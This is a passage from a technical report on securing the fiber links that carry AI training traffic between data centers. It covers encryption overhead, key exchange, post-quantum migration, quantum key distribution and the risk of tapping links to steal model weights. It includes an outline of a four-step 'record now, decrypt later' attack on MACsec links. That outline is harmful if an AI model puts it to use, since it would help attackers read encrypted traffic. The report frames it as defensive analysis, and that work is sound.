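| 1,500-byte payload | 1,538 | 1,570 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 4,096-byte payload | 4,134 | 4,166 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Cheng and Wang claim that an operator has to reserve over 30% more bandwidth for MACsec, which is about right for a link that carries only the smallest frames. A carrier might have some reason to plan for that case, because it doesn't know what its customers will send. A company that trains a model knows its GPUs send gradients and weights in large frames, so it can reserve less.

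Some small frames are unavoidable because machines also send acknowledgements and control messages. If a link carries one 64-byte frame for every frame with a 4,096-byte payload, MACsec needs 1.5% more capacity. That figure would reach 30% only if the link carried about 180 of the 64-byte frames for every large one.

Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* (2017) similarly claims that encryption at layer 2 or 3 reduces a fiber's capacity by more than 20%. For MACsec, this is true only if the average frame is shorter than about 108 bytes.

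IPsec's bandwidth overhead also depends on packet size. On the outbound side of the Singapore test, the encrypted link carried 80.45 Gb/s for 79.92 Gb/s of original traffic, a difference of about 0.7%. Older equipment did much worse with smaller packets. *Long term performance of the SwissQuantum quantum key distribution network* (2012) reports IPsec throughput between 10 and 95% of the input, depending on frame size.

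FlexOsec and the proposed Ethernet version need no extra capacity because they use spare fields in the frame. With 4,096-byte payloads, this saves less than 1% compared with MACsec, far less than the 14.8% that error correction adds on a 400ZR link.

MACsec can also make a full-size frame exceed the network's maximum frame size, because the router adds security fields to it (Cheng and Wang, 2025). Operators can avoid this by setting the limit on the encrypted link at least 32 bytes higher.

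### The effect on a training step

A training step can involve many crossings of the link. Suppose a step takes five seconds, and the sites spend one of those seconds exchanging gradients at full speed. If the software synchronizes 100 layers separately, and each layer requires two crossings, one after the other, the GPUs wait for 200 crossings per step.

On a 100 km link, light takes 98 milliseconds to make the 200 crossings, about 2% of the step. MACsec adds 0.3 microseconds to each crossing, or 0.06 milliseconds in all. With 4,096-byte payloads, its extra bytes also lengthen the one-second transfer by 7.7 milliseconds. The two delays together lengthen the step by about 0.16%. FlexOsec avoids the extra bytes, but if its receiver holds each frame for 6 microseconds, it adds 1.2 milliseconds, or 0.02% of the step.

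These figures are close to the worst case for this example, because training software tries to exchange data while the GPUs are still computing, and the GPUs may not wait at all if it succeeds. If it fails and the number of crossings grows, the fiber delay and the encryption delay grow together, so MACsec's delay at 100 km never exceeds about 0.06% of the time in the fiber. The same reasoning applies to pipeline parallelism, where *GeoPipe* (2025) calculates the idle time between sites by multiplying the time per occurrence by the number of occurrences.

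Estimates of how much distance itself slows training vary widely. Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fiber maker Corning, simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs at two sites. With H100 GPUs, training over 1,000 km of ordinary fiber took about 26 times as long as over 0.3 km. With A100 GPUs, which compute about a third as fast, it took about 4 times as long, because slower computation leaves more time for data to travel while the GPUs are still working.

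NVIDIA reports a much smaller slowdown in a real training run. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs at two sites roughly 1,000 km apart, and kept more than 96% of the throughput of a single site. The simulation synchronized every layer separately, while NVIDIA's software overlapped communication within and between sites. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the GPUs and the software, but the run shows that the large slowdown can be avoided. In either case, encryption adds only a few thousandths of a percent to the delay of each crossing at this distance.

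Weight transfers for reinforcement learning depend more on bandwidth. In one test in *TensorHub* (2026), each GPU that generated answers spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step waiting for weights from another data center. If that traffic filled a link with 1,500-byte payloads, MACsec would add about 0.16 seconds to the wait. The paper's method of sending the weights to one group of GPUs and copying them locally shortened the whole step by 8 seconds.

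### Hollow-core fiber

Replacing the glass core of a fiber with a hollow one saves far more time than encryption adds. Physics World reports that a hollow-core design from the University of Southampton carries signals 45% faster than standard fiber, which cuts delay by about 31%. The design also loses 35% less light.

| Link | Time saved by hollow-core fiber | MACsec delay, including the tag check |
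|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 15 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| 100 km | 152 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| 1,100 km | 1,670 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |

Using hollow-core fiber for about 200 meters of the route would offset the delay from MACsec, and using it for about 4 km would offset the delay from holding a FlexO frame. An operator can therefore reduce delay much more by changing the fiber or shortening the route than by leaving out encryption.

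In the Corning simulations, hollow-core fiber let the GPUs overlap up to 25% more of their communication with computing. The practical benefit was greatest between 10 and 100 km. At 1,000 km, hollow-core fiber reduced the H100 slowdown from about 26 times to 17. Corning has an interest in selling fiber, but some improvement is expected because light travels faster through a hollow core than through glass.

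Hollow-core fiber already works over long distances in the laboratory. *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber* (Hong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports sending 25.6 terabits per second over 1,439 km by passing the light repeatedly around a loop of about 360 km. The researchers work for Microsoft, which is deploying the fiber across its cloud network. Nokia's *Scale-across networking* describes hollow-core fiber as still relatively expensive and at an early stage of mass production.

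### Power and cost

Encryption circuits use little power. On a network operators' mailing list, Tinka (2024) advised engineers to expect an extra 0.3 W at 100 Gb/s and 0.6 W at 400 Gb/s when they turn on encryption in DWDM equipment. This is one operator's rule of thumb. Juniper lists a maximum of 20 W for a 400ZR module, so 0.6 W would add about 3%.

The total extra power is small even on a very large network. At the low end of Meta's figures, two regions would need 80,000 modules at 400 Gb/s, counting both ends. An extra 0.6 W for each comes to 48 kW, or about 0.005% of the power of a one-gigawatt cluster. The heat can still matter in a tightly packed router, and Cisco's *MACsec Configuration Guide* has separate instructions for managing the power of ports that use MACsec.

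The financial cost is harder to estimate, because makers seldom publish a separate price for encryption. For equipment that already includes it, the main expense may be the lost bandwidth. On the same Meta network, replacing a 0.8% loss would take about 310 more wavelengths, and therefore about 620 more modules and router ports. If the routers lack encryption, replacing them or their modules would cost far more.

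IPsec would be the most expensive choice at this scale. Each site in the Singapore test used a firewall with a 100 Gb/s link. Encrypting 16 petabits per second with the same equipment would take 160,000 firewalls in each region.

### Interruptions during key changes

Changing keys doesn't have to interrupt traffic. The Singapore firewalls changed keys every 120 seconds with no effect on the connection. In the SwissQuantum network, encryptors for 2 Gb/s storage links changed keys every minute, and each change took 100 nanoseconds.

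Some early MACsec equipment did much worse. When Keysight triggered key changes on one device while sending frames of many sizes, the device lost 0.169% of the frames, with a packet-loss duration of about 18 seconds. Another device sent the wrong identifier in its key messages, which could delay a key change by six seconds. Keysight didn't name the makers, who may have fixed the faults since 2021.

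An 18-second interruption would last longer than three of the five-second steps in the earlier example. If a 32-bit packet counter forced a link to change keys every six minutes, and each change interrupted traffic for 18 seconds, the link would be down 5% of the time. A 64-bit counter avoids such frequent changes, but operators still have to test that key changes work under full load.

Packet loss on one link can hold up the whole training run because, as Nokia notes, every accelerator in synchronous training waits for the slowest. Gage, of Ciena, says packet loss and uneven delay can slow training dramatically, and that the effect grows with distance. A network with 40,000 links that each change keys once an hour makes nearly a million key changes a day, so a failure rate of one in a million would still interrupt a link about once a day.

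Replacing a key by hand is more disruptive. On Microsoft's private connections to its cloud, the customer enters the MACsec key at both ends. The two ends can't change it at exactly the same moment, so the connection drops until the keys match. Microsoft recommends scheduling a maintenance window, moving traffic to a second link and then changing the key on the idle one. A training operator with enough spare capacity can do the same, but with thousands of links, the two ends of each link need to agree on new keys automatically.

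## Keys for the two ends, and traffic recorded today

AES-GCM protects a link only if both ends have the same key and nobody else does. The key can come from a secret that someone delivers to both sites in advance, or from one that the devices create by exchanging messages. This choice may determine whether an eavesdropper who records the encrypted traffic can read it ten years later.

### From a long-term key to a session key

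MACsec routers encrypt frames with a session key, the secure association key (SAK). They use their long-term key, the connectivity association key (CAK), to protect the SAK's delivery through the MACsec Key Agreement (MKA) protocol, but never to encrypt traffic.

The simplest way to give two routers a CAK is to configure the same random number on both, along with a name that identifies it. This is a pre-shared key. The routers then work as follows:

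1. Each router derives two more keys from the CAK, one to authenticate MKA messages and one to encrypt session keys.
2. The routers exchange authenticated messages, which prove that both have the CAK without revealing it.
3. They choose one router as the key server. On Cisco's 8000-series routers, the lower priority number wins, and a port identifier breaks a tie.
4. The key server generates a session key, encrypts it with the second derived key and sends it to the other router.
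5. Both routers start to encrypt traffic with the session key.

Alternatively, the routers can log in to each other with certificates, using a protocol called EAP-TLS. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority both routers trust, that a public key belongs to a particular device. The login gives both routers a CAK, and MKA then continues as before. Cisco supports both methods. Certificates are easier to manage on a large network, because the operator issues one to each router instead of creating a secret for each link. But the login depends on public-key exchange, the part that a quantum computer would break.

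### How public-key exchange works

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two devices create a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message. Suppose that routers A and B openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. A picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to the sixth power and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. B picks 15, does the same and sends 19. A then raises 19 to the sixth power, and B raises 8 to the fifteenth. Both divide the result by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret.

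The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not 6 or 15, and could try every possibility with numbers this small. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or do similar arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, which allows much shorter keys. The two devices also sign their messages, because otherwise an attacker between them could carry out a separate exchange with each.

Encrypting transponders can use the same mathematics. *Key synchronization for end-to-end ODU service encryption* describes a protocol in which the devices at the two ends first agree on a session key, using Diffie-Hellman or certificates. This key protects only their control messages, which they then use to exchange the keys that encrypt the OTN payload. The protocol also accounts for the network moving traffic to a backup route, which can interrupt a key change.

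Some makers deliver keys separately from the data. Nokia's *Secure optical transport* describes a security management server that manages symmetric keys, which both ends share. Quantum Computing Report's *PacketLight and Quantum XChange partner to deliver crypto agile optical transport solutions* describes transponders that receive their keys from a separate delivery system. Someone who taps only the data fiber would not see those keys. However, a central key server is an attractive target because it may hold the keys for many links.

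### Changing keys without dropping traffic

To change a MACsec session key, the key server generates a new one, assigns it the next key number and sends it encrypted to the other router. The other router gets ready to receive with the new key but keeps sending with the old one. Once it reports that it is ready, both routers start sending with the new key. They keep the old key long enough to decrypt frames that are still in the fiber, then delete it.

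Cisco's routers can change the session key on a timer, at intervals from one minute to 30 days, but the timer is off by default. Frequent changes limit the damage from the theft of a single session key, but they don't help if someone obtains the CAK, because every new session key crosses the link encrypted with a key derived from the CAK. An eavesdropper with the CAK and a recording of the MKA messages can recover all the session keys and then decrypt the traffic.

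The operator therefore has to change the CAK as well, and each new key has to be independent of the last. Engineers can load a series of CAKs into Cisco's routers in advance, each with a start and end time, so that the key can change every day without anyone touching the router. If the newest keys at the two ends don't match but the fallback keys do, the routers switch to the fallback without losing traffic, and switch back after someone corrects the mistake.

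Pre-shared keys are practical even for a very large network if one company controls both ends. At the low end of Meta's figures, a connection between two regions needs 20,000 wavelengths at 800 Gb/s. Giving each wavelength a new 256-bit key every hour for a year takes about 175 million keys, or 5.6 GB. A trusted employee could carry them to the other site on a memory stick. The company would have to protect the stick, load the keys into the routers with software, and delete each key after use.

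### Who holds the keys

A carrier that runs the transponders can also hold the keys, which lets it read the traffic. Some equipment gives the customer a separate login for setting keys, which stops the carrier's ordinary staff from reading them. The customer must still trust the equipment, because the carrier physically controls it and installs its firmware. To keep the carrier from reading the traffic at all, the customer has to encrypt it in its own router or server before handing it over.

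Customers with private connections to Microsoft's cloud store the MACsec key in Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service. Microsoft needs the key because its router is at the other end. It doesn't offer MACsec on connections that customers buy through a carrier, because MACsec encrypts everything on a physical link with one party's key.

### Record now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper who can't read encrypted traffic today can save it and hope to read it later. This is called "record now, decrypt later" or "harvest now, decrypt later". Against a MACsec link with certificate login, it would have four steps:

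1. Record the encrypted traffic, along with the login and MKA messages.
2. Store the recording until someone finds a practical way to break the public-key exchange.
3. Work out the CAK from the login messages.
4. Use the CAK to decrypt the session keys, and the session keys to decrypt the traffic.

The third step may take only one successful attack, because if the routers log in once a month, breaking a single login exposes a month of traffic. Storage is the larger expense, unless the eavesdropper can identify a checkpoint and store only that.

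A large quantum computer could carry out the third step with Shor's algorithm, which breaks both Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. No known quantum computer is close to the necessary size. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a remedy. RSA is an older public-key method that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

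AES would hold up much better. The best known general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search through 2<sup>256</sup> keys to about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion steps a second. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need 2<sup>64</sup> steps, or almost 600 years, which is probably still safe but leaves a smaller margin. *Post-quantum MACsec in Ethernet Networks* therefore recommends using 256-bit keys for MACsec and replacing the public-key part of key agreement. The CAK should have 256 bits too, because an attacker would attack the weaker of the two keys.

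| How the two ends get their keys | If elliptic-curve exchange fails | If someone later steals a long-term secret |
|---|---|---|
| Random 256-bit pre-shared CAK | Recorded traffic stays secret | The thief can read everything recorded under that CAK |
| Certificate login with elliptic curves | The eavesdropper can read recorded traffic | A stolen certificate key doesn't reveal past traffic, if the routers deleted their temporary secrets and old CAKs |
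| Certificate login with elliptic curves and a post-quantum method | Recorded traffic stays secret unless the post-quantum method fails too | Same as above |

A pre-shared key has this advantage only if it is random. An eavesdropper who has recorded one MKA message can guess a CAK, derive the authentication key from it and check whether the message's tag matches, all without contacting either router. A password or a pattern of digits is therefore a poor choice. The sample key in Cisco's guide for its 8000-series routers is such a pattern, and the guide's sample policy selects 128-bit encryption, so an operator should copy neither.

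### How long the secrets have to last

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organization is already late. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the vulnerable encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Weights probably lose their commercial value fairly quickly, because newer models overtake them. But someone who wants a capable model without safeguards, for example to write malicious software, might still use an older one. If the weights need three years of secrecy, replacing the key exchange takes two years, and an attack is eight years away, the operator has three years to spare.

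Training data can need protection for much longer. Text from public websites needs none, but private conversations or medical records may need to stay secret for 30 years. Under the same assumptions, an eavesdropper who captured this private data just before the operator finished the replacement could read it 24 years too early.

Training methods will probably lose their secrecy first, perhaps within a year or two, because competitors may discover them independently and employees take what they know to new jobs. Weights and gradients also reveal less about the methods than source code would. An operator that sends code or internal documents over the same fiber should consider those separately.

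### Post-quantum key exchange

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. NIST's standard for key exchange is ML-KEM. In ML-KEM, one router publishes a set of equations in which small random errors hide a secret. The other router uses the equations to encrypt a random value that only the first router can recover. A related standard, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures. Both standards depend on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve.

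Products often use a hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve method so that an attacker has to break both. According to Inside Quantum Technology's *ADVA Launches World's First Optical Transport Solution with Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the optical equipment maker ADVA introduced this kind of exchange in its encrypting transponders, which can be updated later through software. If elliptic curves fail, a hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM, so mixing in a pre-shared secret would add another layer of protection.

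Forging a signature doesn't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, but secure signatures are still needed to prevent live attacks and protect firmware. The NSA treats firmware signatures as especially urgent because the code that checks them often can't be updated after a device leaves the factory.

### The December 2026 announcements

In the first week of December 2026, *z* became much harder to estimate for some of the cryptography in use. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle the US government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a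 joint statement that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and that they will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems moving sooner. Both companies train large models, so their decision to hurry is informative even though they haven't explained the discoveries.

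The companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their own methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. The official statements also leave out how much computing an attack needs, whether it requires a quantum computer, and whether it works on recorded traffic. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

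The NSA's guidance tells operators to list the algorithms they use for key exchange, signatures and certificates, and to look especially for ones the agency hasn't approved. These include every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521 in the common key-exchange and signature methods. Outside experts have looked for clues in this guidance, including Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda infers that an attack running on ordinary computers has probably broken 256-bit elliptic curves or shown them to be much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also points out that the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary measures, and accepts a widely available hybrid it had previously advised against.

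This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily insecure. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings, gave broader advice, telling people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

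If Valsorda is right, the most exposed training links are those whose routers or transponders agree on keys with 256-bit elliptic curves alone. Traffic someone recorded on those links last year would also be at risk, and upgrading the links now can't protect it. A link with a random 256-bit pre-shared key would be unaffected. No public evidence suggests a weakness in AES-256, and the NSA's guidance concerns public-key methods.

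Part of the confusion came from research that Anthropic had published on 30 November on lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the NSA's warning to this research, but the 5 December statement says the two are unrelated. Anthropic had said that its results have no practical consequences for today's systems but lower its long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of structure. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI improves.

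### Deadlines and products

CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved post-quantum algorithms for national security systems, requires the strongest version of each algorithm: AES with 256-bit keys, ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange and ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures. Stern (2026) gives the main dates. atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027* gives another from NIAP, the US program that evaluates commercial security products for government use.

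| Date | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | Stern |
| January 2028 | NIAP enforces CNSA 2.0 for the products it evaluates | atsec |
| 2030 | All equipment in national security systems should be capable of quantum resistance | Stern |
| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant | Stern |
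| 2035 | NIST's proposed date for disallowing vulnerable public-key methods | Stern |

The 2027 rule has exceptions. According to *The 2027 Procurement Gate*, systems that have already passed certain government evaluations stay approved until their validation ends. A June 2026 executive order also covers civilian agencies. Matishak and Martin report that these agencies' most important systems face deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

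None of this binds a private company that trains models for its own use, but it determines what router and transponder makers build. The company's equipment purchases also matter because a border router may stay in service for years. The NSA warned on 2 December that buyers who ignore quantum resistance could face expensive hardware replacement. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency is concerned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

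MACsec is catching up on post-quantum security through its certificate login. Cisco's plan (2025) listed post-quantum work on MKA itself as "pre-standard". Cisco's *Quantum-Ready Migration Guide* describes MACsec with ML-KEM between office switches and a line of enterprise routers. For the larger routers that connect data centers, Cisco (2026) planned to add post-quantum certificate login in software release 26.3.1, on every model that supports MACsec. Operators would then not have to replace hardware that already encrypts.

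Cisco's 8000-series routers can also get keys from an outside source through the Secure Key Integration Protocol (SKIP). One router requests a key from a key server at its site and receives it with an identifier. It sends only the identifier to the other router, which uses it to request the matching key from its local server. An eavesdropper on the link can see the identifier but can't use it without access to a server. The security then depends on how the two servers came to share the key.

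Optical equipment makers are further along with post-quantum key exchange. Ciena's *1.6T quantum safe encryption* advertises it with AES-256-GCM at 1.6 terabits per second. ISE Magazine's *Quantum-Safe Networking Trial Achieves 1.6 Tb/s Encryption on Live Optical Network* reports that Ciena's older 800 Gb/s encryption equipment can add post-quantum support, and Fierce Network's *Ciena, Toshiba complete quantum networking trial on live Midwest network* describes such changes as software upgrades. An operator still has to check that its installed version has the feature and that neither end will fall back to the older key exchange.

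### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates a shared key by sending very weak pulses of light, ideally single photons. In the best-known version, the sender chooses at random between two ways of encoding each bit in a photon's polarization, and the receiver chooses at random how to measure each photon. They then compare their choices over an ordinary channel and keep only the bits where the choices matched.

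An eavesdropper who measures a photon has to guess the encoding. They guess wrong half the time, and a photon they resend after a wrong guess gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time. Measuring every photon therefore causes errors in about a quarter of the bits that the two ends keep. The ends compare a sample of these bits and discard the key if they find too many errors. Otherwise, they shorten the key to remove whatever the eavesdropper might have learned.

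QKD is attractive because no future computer or mathematical discovery can extract the key from a recording. That argument is stronger after December 2026. But QKD produces only the key, and AES still encrypts the traffic.

Trials have shown that QKD works with data center equipment. The IPsec test between two data centers in Singapore ran QKD over 46 km of installed fiber for 45 days and produced about 7,400 bits of key a second. Replacing the keys for 20,000 wavelengths every hour would take about 1,400 bits a second, so the key rate isn't an obstacle at that distance. In the more recent trial with Ciena, Toshiba's QKD servers supplied keys for 1.6 Tb/s encryption on Quantum Corridor's live commercial network, in combination with post-quantum cryptography.

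Distance is a serious obstacle for QKD because its signals can't pass through ordinary amplifiers, which would destroy the information in single photons. Ordinary fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer, so over the 1,100 km between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, one photon in 10<sup>22</sup> would arrive. A sender emitting a billion photons a second would wait about 300,000 years for one to arrive. Laboratory systems that combine light from both ends at a midpoint have passed 1,000 km, but at that distance they produce far less than one bit of key a second.

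Operators get around this with relay stations, each of which receives the key from one neighbor and passes it to the next. The key is readable inside every relay, so an operator would have to guard huts that never hold a key under ordinary encryption. QKD between buildings in the same region avoids this problem.

The NSA does not support QKD for national security systems and doesn't expect to certify it. The Quantum Insider's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022) quotes the agency's view that post-quantum cryptography is cheaper and easier to maintain than QKD. QKD needs special equipment, and real devices can have flaws that the theory doesn't cover. An attacker can also stop QKD from producing keys by disturbing the light. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also declines to endorse QKD for government or military use.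 In January 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly concluded that QKD was suitable only for niche uses and that post-quantum cryptography should come first.

QKD also can't prove who is at the other end. As with Diffie-Hellman exchange, the sites must authenticate their ordinary messages with a pre-shared secret or digital signatures. An operator that can deliver a secret to both sites could deliver enough keys to encrypt the link without QKD. QKD would still avoid repeated deliveries and leave no stockpile of future keys to steal, but the operator would have to buy and maintain a second optical system.

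## Does multi-site training make fiber tapping a larger threat?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Traffic that used to stay inside one guarded building now crosses public ground.
2. That traffic is valuable.
3. Capable attackers can reach the fiber and record what it carries.
4. The traffic is unencrypted, or its encryption can fail.

Cheng and Wang made a similar argument when they asked the IEEE for a new standard in January 2026. A weak form of their conclusion is hard to avoid. Someone who taps a cable outside gets nothing from a training run that stays in one building, so multi-site training increases the threat if a tap has any chance of success. The size of the increase depends on how accurate each premise is, and above all on encryption.

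### Traffic between buildings

Meta and Microsoft have both built networks to carry training traffic over tens or hundreds of kilometers. One objection to the idea that this makes tapping a larger threat is that the most important stage of training still happens in one place. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, pre-training, the long first stage, typically runs at a single site because it is the most sensitive to delay. Reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation can run elsewhere.

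Not all operators keep pre-training in one building. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 across several. The article, parts of which its author produced with an AI tool, also lists model weights, optimizer state and datasets among the data that moves between sites. An operator that keeps pre-training in one building therefore sends less traffic over public ground, but it may still send complete copies of the model.

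A better objection is that weights crossed public ground before multi-site training existed, since a company that serves a model from ten data centers has to send each one a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Such approval is practical for occasional transfers, when the company can also encrypt the file before sending it, but not for a training run that sends its weights at every five-second step, or about 17,000 times a day. The run also exposes the model before any customer can use it.

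Splitting a run can even protect the model if each site stores only some of the layers, because a burglar or dishonest employee at one site can then steal only part of the model. It is uncertain how much this helps, because RAND warns that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

### What a thief would gain

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. They need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

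Tapping a training link doesn't necessarily expose the model's weights. If an operator sends only gradients or periodic updates between sites, the weights don't cross the link. They do cross it in fully sharded training, checkpoint transfers and reinforcement learning across sites.

An unfinished model is worth less than a finished one, but weights recorded on the last day of a run would be very close to the final ones. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to four bits, which would shrink a trillion parameters from 2 TB to 0.5 TB. The eavesdropper could save storage by rounding the weights as they arrive, but would still need the same number of receivers.

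The value of stealing a model may also rise as companies use their best models internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory's model would be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for sales to customers. A rival couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, so it would have a stronger motive to steal it.

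### Who could record it

RAND lists eavesdropping and wiretaps among 38 ways to steal weights, and notes that capturing weights in transit could be enough to steal them without any other attack. But its examples of eavesdropping are a Soviet laser microphone from 1947 and a flaw in the video-call service Zoom. Neither involves fiber, so the list is weak evidence that anyone can record a modern training link.

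The published tapping experiments don't settle this question, because the Swedish researchers modeled a 10 Gb/s signal rather than a fiber full of coherent wavelengths. But the NSA and GCHQ copied entire data flows between data centers in 2013. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The lack of a known case is therefore not very reassuring, though it isn't evidence of a secret one.

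Whether multi-site training makes fiber tapping a larger threat depends on the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect models from operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An attacker on that scale would also have a state's existing infrastructure and access built up over decades. It could afford many coherent receivers, which are sold commercially, and might already have a relationship with the carrier.

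A criminal group would have more trouble. It would have to install equipment along the route, store terabytes of traffic and work out how the training software had divided the model. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what ordinary hackers could do, but they disagreed widely about the group of attacks that includes eavesdropping. A leading intelligence agency could presumably record a few wavelengths, but it is much less reasonable to assume that everyone who might want the model could.

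### What operators say they encrypt

Meta is the only company here that has specifically described securing its training links. It says it uses MACsec on the connections between the backend aggregation switches that join regions into large training clusters.

The statement leaves out other links. In one of Meta's examples, five data center buildings connect to the aggregation layer through a special group of switches in each building. Meta doesn't mention encrypting those connections. It tries to keep them short, but even a short link between buildings can cross a public road.

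Microsoft uses MACsec when traffic in Azure, its cloud service, moves between data centers outside the physical boundaries it controls, according to its *Define network encryption requirements*. Microsoft calls its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites Azure data centers, so this policy probably covers them. However, Microsoft doesn't mention encryption in its announcement of the network between those sites. It describes a dedicated network that extends the sites' internal GPU networks, and these networks may have different equipment and rules from the rest of Azure. The policy is also unclear about whether fiber that Microsoft owns but doesn't guard counts as inside its boundaries.

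Google (2017) wrote that it automatically encrypts traffic that leaves a physical boundary it controls, such as traffic between data centers. Google Cloud now says that Google encrypts traffic both within and between its data centers. Google uses a protocol called PSP, which can run in a server's network card and gives each connection its own key. The policy excludes the special links between chips inside an AI supercomputer, but traffic between distant sites would presumably use the ordinary network, which the policy covers.

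Google's method has an advantage for training links because border routers never handle the data in readable form if the network card encrypts it. Google also combines elliptic curves with the post-quantum method ML-KEM when two services agree on a key.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has the broadest policy. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says AWS encrypts all data on the network between its data centers at the physical layer before the data leave a secured facility. AWS adds a second layer of encryption to several kinds of customer traffic between regions. Neither statement mentions training, but "all data" should cover training traffic if it uses that network.

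OpenAI's position is harder to judge because the company relies on other companies' data centers. It trains frontier models at a site with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, so Oracle and Microsoft may control the encryption on the links. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the security of its research supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists "private network links" among the protections for unreleased weights, but a private link isn't necessarily encrypted, as Google and Yahoo discovered in 2013.

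OpenAI has also proposed a stronger protection. The Decoder reports that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and only authorized GPUs could decrypt them. Someone tapping any link could not read the weights without a GPU's keys. In a training run, the GPUs would also have to encrypt the weights again each time they sent them, because every training step changes the weights.

| Company | What it says it encrypts | Does it refer to training links? |
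|---|---|---|
| Meta | Links between aggregation switches, with MACsec | Yes |
| Microsoft | Azure traffic outside its physical boundaries, with MACsec | No |
| Google | Traffic within and between data centers, with PSP where the network cards support it | No |
| Amazon | All data between its secured facilities, at the physical layer | No |
| OpenAI | Weights until they reach the GPU (a proposal) | No |

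A general encryption policy is still good evidence that a company encrypts its training links. Leaving them unencrypted would require an exception, and MACsec adds too little delay on a long link to justify one. But training networks often use newer and faster switches than the rest of a company's network, and some of those switches may not support MACsec, so an exception could plausibly arise without anyone wanting it.

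### When encryption fails

Encryption can also fail after an operator has turned it on, as Cisco's CloudSec did. Small mistakes are likely in a large network. Suppose a configuration error left 20 of the 20,000 wavelengths between two Meta regions, or 0.1%, unencrypted. If the operator sent a full set of weights in each exchange, spread at random over all the wavelengths, an eavesdropper who recorded those 20 would see about 63% of the weights after 1,000 exchanges. The eavesdropper would first have to find the right fibers, and routers that refuse to send unencrypted traffic would prevent the mistake.

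A weakness in the key agreement method would be worse because it could affect every link at once. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this possibility harder to dismiss.

The fourth premise therefore means very different things for unencrypted and encrypted links. A capable eavesdropper needs only access and equipment if the link is unencrypted. With encryption, they also need a flaw, a stolen key or an operator's mistake, and may record traffic for years without getting one.

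### What the security levels ask of links

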